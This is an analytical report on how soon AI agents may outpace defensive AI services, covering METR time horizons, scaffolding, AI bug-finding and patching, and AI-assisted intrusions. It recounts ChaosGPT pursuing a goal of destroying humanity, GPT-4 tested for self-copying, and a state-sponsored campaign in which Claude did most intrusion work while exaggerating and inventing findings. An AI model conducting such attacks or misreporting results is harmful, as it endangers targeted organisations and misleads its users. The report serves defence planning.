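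People also still choose most of what the agents work on. Anthropic says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. In one of its tests, Claude is asked to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, while Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast on average in April 2026. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce equally good judgement about which problems matter. It argues that research would keep speeding up even without that judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible, but people would still be directing the work, and more of it than before.

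### Whether Drexler would call these agents services

Drexler would probably count the agents now used in AI research as services. People choose the problems, each task has an end, and other people judge the results. His report described agents as "a class of service-providing products", so an agent that debugs training code for an engineer fits his model easily. Nothing at Anthropic or OpenAI resembles the single self-modifying agent that he argued against. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that even McCandlish, who expects research to keep speeding up, reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

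But Drexler also wrote that agents were not "a natural or necessary engine of progress". They may not have been necessary, but they now do much of the work of AI research. Specialised tools came first, as he predicted, and some were useful. But the reported gains from them are small compared with those that came with general agents. Anthropic's engineers used to copy short pieces of code from a chatbot. Their output began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when it could work alone for longer.

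For a defence plan, how capable these agents are matters more than whether they count as services. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting after another, found the faulty one and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. Claude was working as a long-task agent, and much of an attacker's work is also searching an unfamiliar system for a weak point. Because long-task agents are already helping to do AI research, defenders can't count on automated research to deliver its best services years before such agents arrive. A unified agent may still be some way off.

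### What faster research does to a head start

Faster research shortens the parts of the head start that consist of research. In the invented example, the laboratory needs four months to turn its model into an agent, and at double speed it would need two. The criminal group waits 16 months for a comparable model and takes another four to build its agent. If research doubles in speed everywhere, those delays shrink to eight months and two, and the group's agent arrives on 1 November 2031, only ten months after the repair service. Doubling the speed of research doesn't double the speed at which hospitals install repairs. If the hardening still takes 18 months, defenders finish eight months after the group's agent arrives, instead of two months before.

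The pace may also rise beyond double, because a better model speeds up work on the next one. At a steady double speed, 24 months of research at the old pace takes 12. If the speed starts at double and doubles again over the following year, the same work takes about nine. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data. Anthropic has already found that code review is a bottleneck, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

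A speedup confined to the leading laboratory, by contrast, could lengthen the defenders' head start over the criminals. Suppose the laboratory has the repair service ready on 1 July 2030, six months early, while the criminals' agent still arrives on 1 September 2032. If defenders get the service at once, their head start grows from 20 months to 26. Such a speedup is possible, because the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased, according to The Indian Express. But a hospital can't use an unreleased model, so the gain would disappear if the laboratory withheld the service for six months.

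## How long it takes to turn a capable model into an agent

In the invented example, the laboratory takes four months to turn its model into an agent. The simplest agents take far less time to build, because they need only the model and a short program.

### How an agent loop works

A language model takes in text and returns text. It can act only if some other program carries out what it writes and reports back. Suppose a user wants an agent to fix a calendar app that shows the wrong day in leap years:

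1. Goal: the user describes the fault, and the program puts the description into a prompt that also explains which tools the model may use.
2. Plan: the model replies with some reasoning and a command, perhaps to search the code for the word "February".
3. Tool call: the program picks the command out of the reply and runs it.
4. Result: the program adds the command's output to a transcript of everything so far.
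5. Next step: the program sends the whole transcript back to the model, which replies with another command. The cycle repeats while the model edits the code, runs the tests and reads the error messages.
6. Stop rule: the loop ends when the model sends an agreed finishing command, or when the program reaches a limit on steps or spending.

The transcript is the model's only memory of the job. On a long job it can grow beyond what the model can read at once, and the program then has to shorten it without losing anything important.

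Turning a capable model into a coding agent can take about 200 lines of code. The published agent mini-SWE-agent has 100 lines for the agent itself and about 100 more for the startup script and the connections to the model and the computer, according to its description on PyPI, the public index of Python software. SWE-bench, the project that runs the SWE-bench Verified test, reports that the agent scored 65% on it in July 2025. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* describes the test as 500 real faults from 12 open-source Python projects, each checked by engineers to make sure it was a fair problem. An experienced programmer could write 200 lines in a day or two, but nobody needs to because the code is free to download.

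### The first loops

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Sixteen days later, on 30 March, a developer named Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that turned GPT-4 into an agent by having it break a user's goal into smaller tasks and work through them with web searches and files.

The delay was even shorter than that, because before the release OpenAI had let outside testers run GPT-4 in a similar loop to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources. The testers found it ineffective at both.

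Someone gave a version of Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it got little further than searching the web for weapons and posting on Twitter. Auto-GPT was not much better at ordinary work, where users found that it often repeated the same step, lost track of what it had already done, or ran up a bill without finishing. METR later estimated that GPT-4, running as an agent, had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person three and a half minutes.

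The definition of agent lead time requires an agent about as capable as the service. Building a loop that ran GPT-4 as an agent took about two weeks, but building a good one took much longer. GPT-4 could already explain a page of code or draft a contract well enough to be useful, but the agents people built from it failed at most jobs that needed more than a few correct steps in a row.

### Agents that work for hours

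OpenAI released Operator, its first agent for operating a computer, in January 2025. It looked at a web page, then clicked and typed to fill in forms or place orders. Its model combined the vision of GPT-4o, released the previous May, with extra reinforcement learning. Operator came about eight months after GPT-4o, which could already read a screen.

The delay has since almost vanished, because developers now do this training before they release the model. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, could use a computer from the start. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the makers of Devin, a coding agent, were adding Astra to their product on the day it launched in September. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. On 17 November, 11 weeks after releasing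 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra inside ChatGPT Work, its product for professional tasks. OpenAI claims that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multi-step assignments, at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

Coding agents improved over the same period. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls that in late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look anything up online. By late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and had built a workplace chat app in that time.

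A company's best example is weak evidence of what an agent can usually do. METR's time horizons are a more systematic measure. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January, in a release called Time Horizon 1.1, and added newer models over the following months.

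| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

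The first four values date from January, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, the horizon grew about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, or one doubling every five months. It has grown faster since 2024.

But in the 32 months between those two models, developers trained a series of better models, each of which also provided better services. They did not spend that time turning GPT-4 into an agent that could work for five hours, so the gap doesn't measure how long that would take.

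### How METR computes a horizon

The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. These people have about five years' experience on average but, like a new contractor, start each task without knowing the code. METR then runs each model six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating.

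Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. It has the form

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

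The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that on METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points make *k* about 0.8. The same curve would put GPT-5's 95% horizon below four minutes and its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 95% or 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks, but these estimates show how quickly the usable task length shrinks for someone who can't tolerate failures.

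Differences in required reliability could matter a great deal to defenders. Suppose an attacker can discard failed attempts and needs only 50% success, while a hospital needs 80% before it lets an agent repair its software. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon, a gap of roughly two and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the hospital gets an agent it can use for tasks of a given length about ten months after the attacker does. The lag shrinks if the hospital can test each repair and discard the bad ones, because it can then use a less reliable agent too.

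Retrying also has limits. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so further attempts could help only with the rest. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time.

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

METR's analysis of its method (2026) says that its roughly 230 tasks take from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours. When an agent completes nearly all of them, the point where the curve of success rate against task length crosses 50% depends on a handful of the longest tasks. One more success or failure among them can move the estimate by hours. METR's stated uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction.

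The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and the times for the rest are estimates. Changing the tasks can also shift a model's result considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214 when METR moved to the new set.

So "at least 16 hours" is good evidence that early Mythos could do most of METR's tasks, but it doesn't show whether its true horizon was 16 hours or 60. In November METR published new measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).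 Judgement lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Hours on a test, minutes at work

Records from inside companies suggest that agents are much less dependable on real jobs. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's November figures for research tasks that employees gave to coding agents. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. If success falls smoothly with task length, these figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours.

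The average combines very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so better models may not explain all of the rise since March.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such records to argue that METR's horizons badly overstate what agents can do. After an adjustment in the agents' favour, he puts the real horizon at 80% success at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's data are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

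Part of this gap comes from how people measure time. An OpenAI engineer who knows the code may finish in one hour what would take METR's contractor several. Naam says forecasters had put this difference at up to a factor of ten, which would still leave a threefold or fourfold gap. Real tasks also have vague instructions and no automatic scorer, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. Naam is probably right that a company can't give an agent with a 16-hour horizon two days of an employee's work and expect it back finished.

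But his argument doesn't imply a longer agent lead time. Whatever makes an agent fail at a vague task also makes a service built on the same model fail, so both dates move later together. Some of an attacker's work may also be closer to METR's tasks than to an OpenAI researcher's, because a program can check immediately whether a login succeeded.

### What scaffolding adds and what training adds

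Anyone who can send requests to a model can write scaffolding for it. Further training requires data, computing power, and either the model's weights or a developer willing to train the model for its customers. If most of an agent's ability came from scaffolding, a criminal group could do nearly all the work of building one without help.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared five types of improvement made after a model's main training: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, selection among several answers, and the generation of better data. They estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to raise performance by the same amount. Most improvements matched the effect of more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

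If the leading developers multiply their training computation by four every year, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth and a twentyfold gain about 26. An outsider with an older model and a good new technique could catch up by that much, at least on tasks where the technique works. Davidson and colleagues expected such improvements to be difficult to govern because so many people could make them.

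Their figures combine scaffolding with fine-tuning (light retraining). Together these typically cost less than 1% of the original training, or under $1 million for a model that cost $100 million. Since that estimate, developers have begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning, so a criminal group could probably not reproduce all the training behind a leading agent for 1% of the model's cost.

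Newer comparisons show that the value of scaffolding depends heavily on the task. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026 it tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolding programs. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard program, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long transcript.

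On this test, better scaffolding removed nearly all of the model's failures. OpenAI may have trained Astra to work with those features, in which case some of the gain came from training and the same software would help another model less. Either way, a safety test with the plainer program would have underestimated what the model could do. An evaluator who uses such a test to estimate when dangerous agents will arrive may put A too late.

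Scaffolding seems to matter less in coding than it used to. The team that built SWE-agent later built mini-SWE-agent, which is a hundredth of the size, and says it works nearly as well. SWE-bench now runs every model in mini-SWE-agent by default, so that differences in score reflect the models. In 2023, Auto-GPT gave GPT-4 more elaborate scaffolding and still couldn't keep it on task. The most likely explanation is that developers have since trained models to do what early scaffolding tried to supply, such as planning, checking results and trying something else after an error.

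A criminal group with access to a recent model therefore already has most of a coding agent. It doesn't need to repeat the developer's training, because the results of that training are in the weights.

### Whether a unified agent exists

As of November 2026, no known system pursues open-ended goals of its own across many domains for months or years. Writing such a goal into a prompt is easy, as ChaosGPT's user showed, but pursuing it competently is hard once the first plan fails, the transcript fills up and the situation changes.

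Convincing evidence would come from a system that worked for months towards a broad aim without people assigning its tasks. It would have to choose its own intermediate goals in several unrelated fields, drop those that stopped being useful, and get the money or computing power it needed. An agent that builds an app in 30 hours meets only one of these conditions, and only slightly, by choosing its own next step.

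Some abilities that a unified agent would need are already appearing. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an account by enthusiastic early users, describes the model directing other agents and staying coherent through billions of tokens (fragments of text) in a single run, but these are impressions, not measurements. Researchers have also begun to directly test how models pursue goals. The SWE-bench team's CodeClash, released in November 2025, gives models a goal instead of a task.

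Models do less well on broader tests of work. Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Researchers at OpenAI said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though one who works on the first stage of training credited an agent with important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

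An open-ended goal requires a model to choose what is worth doing, and METR's November tests also found models weakest at this. That supports Shah's guess that long-range planning would come late. But The Indian Express reports that METR saw signs at Anthropic that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, so the delay may not be long.

### The lead time for each grade

| Grade of agent | Earlier lead time | Lead time by late 2026 |
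|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | 16 days, from GPT-4 to Auto-GPT | None, since the software is free |
| Long-task agent | About 8 months, from GPT-4o to Operator | None for the developer; at most a few weeks for a skilled outsider |
| Unified agent | None built | Unknown |

The estimate for outsiders comes from METR's own routine. When METR gets a new model, it tries the model on a small set of tasks, chooses and adjusts the scaffolding, runs the full set and reviews the results. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, and building a working agent is only the first part.

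Dai's claim was therefore true of agent loops from the beginning, and it has become roughly true of long-task agents. In 2023 and 2024, developers still had to add training to a finished model before it could work alone for long. They now train for agency before release, so the model that provides a service already has an agent's abilities. Many services also run as agents. For example, a system that repairs software has to read code, run tests and try again, which is the same loop an attacker would use.

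For the laboratory's own agent, this reduces A − S to about zero, and it can be negative. S begins only when defenders can use the service, while the laboratory can run its agents as soon as training ends. In July 2026, Anthropic finished training one of the models that METR examined, and it was still unreleased when METR reported in early November. If a laboratory gave defenders a repair service four months after it started using the same model as an agent, the head start would be minus four months.

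An outsider still has to wait for the model, so the defenders' head start over the criminal group shrinks to the diffusion lag. In the invented example, that lag is 16 months, and the defenders need 18. They would have a longer head start only if they got access earlier or models spread more slowly.

Unified agents are the only kind of agent over which bounded services could have a head start without anyone arranging it. More than three and a half years after GPT-4, developers have built many useful services but no unified agent, which is consistent with Drexler's expectation that services would come first. We can't tell from this how much longer the gap will last. Defenders also can't use that time only to prepare for unified agents, because agents that carry out long tasks are already here.

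## When AI became able to find and fix software flaws

In the invented example, the repair service is ready on a single day. Real services have matured in pieces, because repairing software involves five jobs of very different difficulty:

1. Find: someone notices code that an attacker could misuse.
2. Confirm: they prove the flaw is real, usually with an input that makes the program crash.
3. Patch: they write a change that removes the flaw.
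4. Test: they check that the patch works and breaks nothing else.
5. Accept: a maintainer, the person who looks after the software, agrees to include the patch.

AI systems are now very good at finding software flaws, and good at confirming those that cause a visible crash. They write patches quickly and cheaply, but their tests miss many bad patches. People still decide which patches to accept, and this has become the slowest step.

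### The first finds in real software

In August 2024, DARPA (2024) reported that a system in the semifinal of its AI Cyber Challenge had found a real bug in SQLite, a very widely used open-source database engine. This prompted Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, to try its own system, Big Sleep, on SQLite. The team had built Big Sleep with Google DeepMind.

Big Sleep put a Gemini model in an agent loop with tools for browsing code and running a debugger. The team gave the model recent changes to SQLite and prompted it to look for related flaws. Google Project Zero (2024) reports that the model's first test failed because it needed an unavailable extension. The model then looked for a built-in alternative and wrote a new query that crashed the program. SQLite's developers received the report in early October and fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official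 release.

Fuzzing for 150 CPU-hours had failed to find the flaw, but the team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. Google's claim to a first covered only exploitable memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. ITPro pointed out that other AI tools had already found other types of flaws.

In July 2025, Google reported a more important find, saying Big Sleep had helped identify a SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use. The flaw affected every version before 3.50.2, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025). Google Cloud believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attack in this way. Google's threat analysts also contributed to the discovery, so the model again started with good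 clues about where to look.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, succeeded its Cyber Grand Challenge and used real open-source software instead of a simplified operating system. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finalists' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand so that they could not have been in any model's training data. Teams earned up to six points for a patch and up to two for proof of a flaw, and lost points for late or wrong submissions.

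The systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

These totals pool all seven systems, so someone running just one would probably find and patch fewer flaws. The totals are also not quite comparable with the semifinal's, because in the semifinal a system had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could score, and the organisers later dropped that rule.

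DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any successful submission, including a correct assessment of someone else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That figure is also misleading, because several teams often paid to fix the same flaw.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, with patches for 11, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. Every finalist found at least one. DARPA then paid the teams to keep looking, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

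To see how much the language models had contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same software. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs, which often need input in a strict format. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Like Big Sleep, the models helped most when they had a place to start, and 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that identified a recent change to the code.

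The final also tested whether the systems could keep running. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, largely because its system stayed active throughout. One program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably crashed two rival systems. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper, explains that the finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software. Attackers can therefore study and run them too.

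### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, proof of each of 63 planted flaws and asked it for patches. For 53 of the flaws, it produced a patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Two experts then read those patches and judged 20 of them (38%) wrong. A simpler patching agent did worse, with 26 of 57 (46%) wrong. Team Atlanta did better in the final, with 16% of its patches wrong, as did the runner-up, Trail of Bits, with 21%.

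Many of the bad patches treated the symptom rather than the cause. When a program could get stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds. Other patches blocked one way of triggering a flaw but left another open. Another patch fixed a crash in an image library but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges, which no existing test checked for.

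These agents used models from 2025, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but someone still has to check for them. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model use, while checking them by hand took a person-week.

More automatic testing can help catch wrong patches. Shellphish, another finalist, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, and none of its patches was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because of the strict filtering and partly because of which flaws Shellphish happened to patch. However, if a strict filter discards the patch for a flaw, the flaw stays open.

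### CodeMender and Aardvark

Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced agents that repair software flaws in October 2025. Google DeepMind's CodeMender runs a Gemini model with a debugger, fuzzers and programs that analyse code. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, explain that CodeMender looks for the root cause of a flaw, writes a patch and uses another model to compare the old code with the new. If the comparison turns up a problem, the agent tries again.

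Open-source projects accepted 72 of CodeMender's fixes in its first six months. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches Google submitted, so the acceptance rate is unknown. Google researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, so the 72 acceptances show that maintainers of large projects will accept patches from an AI system if somebody competent has checked them.

CodeMender can also protect code against flaws that nobody has found. The team used it on libwebp, an image library in which attackers had exploited a flaw in 2023 to break into iPhones. CodeMender added annotations that make the compiler insert checks on memory use. According to Popa and Flynn, these checks would have made that flaw unexploitable, along with most others of its kind in the annotated code.

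OpenAI's Aardvark used GPT-5 rather than fuzzing to find software flaws. It first read a whole codebase to work out what the software had to protect, then examined each new change. When it suspected a flaw, it tried to trigger it in an isolated copy of the program. If that worked, it attached a proposed patch for a person to review. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* reports that Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test codebases. Ten of the flaws it found in open-source software had received CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue.

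In March 2026 OpenAI renamed the system Codex Security and opened it to ordinary business customers. It had scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and reported 792 critical flaws and 10,561 serious ones. OpenAI said false alarms had fallen by more than half since the first trials, but without the starting rate it is hard to know how many remained. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic had launched a similar product, Claude Code Security, a few weeks earlier.

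### More finds than maintainers can fix

Maintainers told OpenAI that they already had plenty of reports and that too many were poor. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a false report can take hours to rule out. curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws and threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its developers' time. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* on Michael Tsai's blog, its lead developer later received a report from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had at first given only to selected defenders. He was a little amused that the AI itself had labeled the report's five flaws "confirmed".

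Outside checks suggest that most of the serious flaws Mythos reports are real, though. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 90.6% to be real. The model was worse at judging severity. Only 62.4% of the 1,752 were as serious as it had estimated.

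Even accurate reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws disclosed | Known to be patched | Share patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). Between the two dates, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day, so the backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled.

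In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that maintainers were still within the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November, that period explained much less about why flaws remained unpatched. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws disclosed by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those flaws. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true figure could be higher.

Outsiders have struggled to check the numbers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that Anthropic had withheld the details and that almost none of the flaws had patches. VulnCheck, a security company, found that Anthropic's public list had stayed at 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but that reason no longer applies once people have installed the patches.

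Repairs go much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Businesses using another Anthropic tool, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, with a less capable model than Mythos. These organisations had paid staff and didn't need to persuade anyone outside to accept their fixes.

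Google has tried to reduce the work for volunteers by sending a patch with each report. Since July 2026 it has used CodeMender to write patches for memory flaws that its free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, finds in C and C++ projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing* that many AI-written patches take up more of maintainers' time than they save. Google's engineers therefore review each CodeMender patch, and Google sends none to projects that ban AI-written code.

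### Whether these are bounded services

These systems are bounded services by Drexler's definition. Each has a fixed job, such as checking one code change or repairing one flaw, and a person usually decides what to do with the result. Aardvark may monitor a codebase for months, but it does so as a long series of small tasks.

Most of them also run as agent loops, as Big Sleep did. CodeMender now combines security tools with what Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* calls "a selection of models", which means much of its ability comes from general models that could do other work. The service is built from agent loops, so it can't have arrived before them. The most productive finders of 2026 also appeared just as general models became able to work on software for hours at a time.

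Trail of Bits, one of the finalists, divided the work into small steps and used language models only where older tools fell short, avoiding the most expensive reasoning models. Theori, another finalist, gave its agents much more freedom. Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, but only because Theori lost more points for wrong submissions. This is some evidence that a system built from limited parts could compete with a more autonomous one, at least in 2025, although both depended on general models.

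Drexler's order, in which bounded services come before unified agents, fits finding flaws better than fixing them. Fuzzers helped defenders find some kinds of flaw for years, but they can't write patches. Useful automatic repair of ordinary software arrived only with general models working as agents, so defenders had no similar period of earlier help with fixing flaws.

### Three dates for the defensive service

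| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First real find | October 2024 |
| Routine useful finds | March 2026 |
| Routine accepted patches | May 2026 for companies fixing their own code; not yet for open-source projects in November 2026 |

Big Sleep found its first SQLite flaw in October 2024. The contest system had found a different SQLite bug two months earlier, but Project Zero was looking for something more serious and found a flaw that an attacker could probably have exploited.

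The date when AI began finding flaws routinely is more debatable. Every finalist found real flaws in August 2025, but expert teams with large budgets had spent two years preparing those systems. By March 2026, an ordinary business could turn on a similar service and get useful reports. Someone who wants independent evidence of accuracy would choose May, when the outside firms' checks of Mythos became public.

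The date for accepted patches depends on who owns the code. The 2,100 fixes in three weeks are good evidence that companies were routinely accepting patches by May, although the number comes from the company selling the tool. In open-source projects, Google's engineers were still checking every CodeMender patch in July, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported had no known patch in November.

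The service date, S, is therefore about May 2026 for a software company with its own engineers. A hospital mostly runs code that other people maintain, including volunteers, and S has not arrived yet for much of that code.

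## When AI became able to attack networks unaided, and which came first

After finding a flaw, an attacker who wants to steal a hospital's records still has to get in, reach the right computer and take the data out before anyone stops them. Criminals have automated parts of this work for decades, so the important date for defenders is when an AI system could first do nearly all of it with little or no human help.

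That date depends on whether one counts the first demonstration, repeatable success or use at scale.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

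Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of each intrusion. People chose the targets and approved the move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, the use of stolen logins, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic based its estimate partly on the number and speed of requests, and these are a better guide to how busy Claude was than to who did the difficult parts.

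Some security researchers outside Anthropic doubted that the attack had been so autonomous. They asked why spies would get such reliable work from a model that often frustrated legitimate users, and complained that the company had published no technical traces for other defenders to check. Anthropic's findings partly support the doubt about reliability. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

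Even if the true share was well below 80%, AI was doing a large part of the work in real break-ins by September 2025. But the AI still needed people at every important decision, so the campaign was not unaided.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has tried to measure what they can do without human help. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which are grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

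Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated network attack, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos was also the first model to solve a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

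The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, with only ten attempts each, although the result on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement. An attacker who can retry may not need a higher success rate, but in a real company the first failure might alert the security staff.

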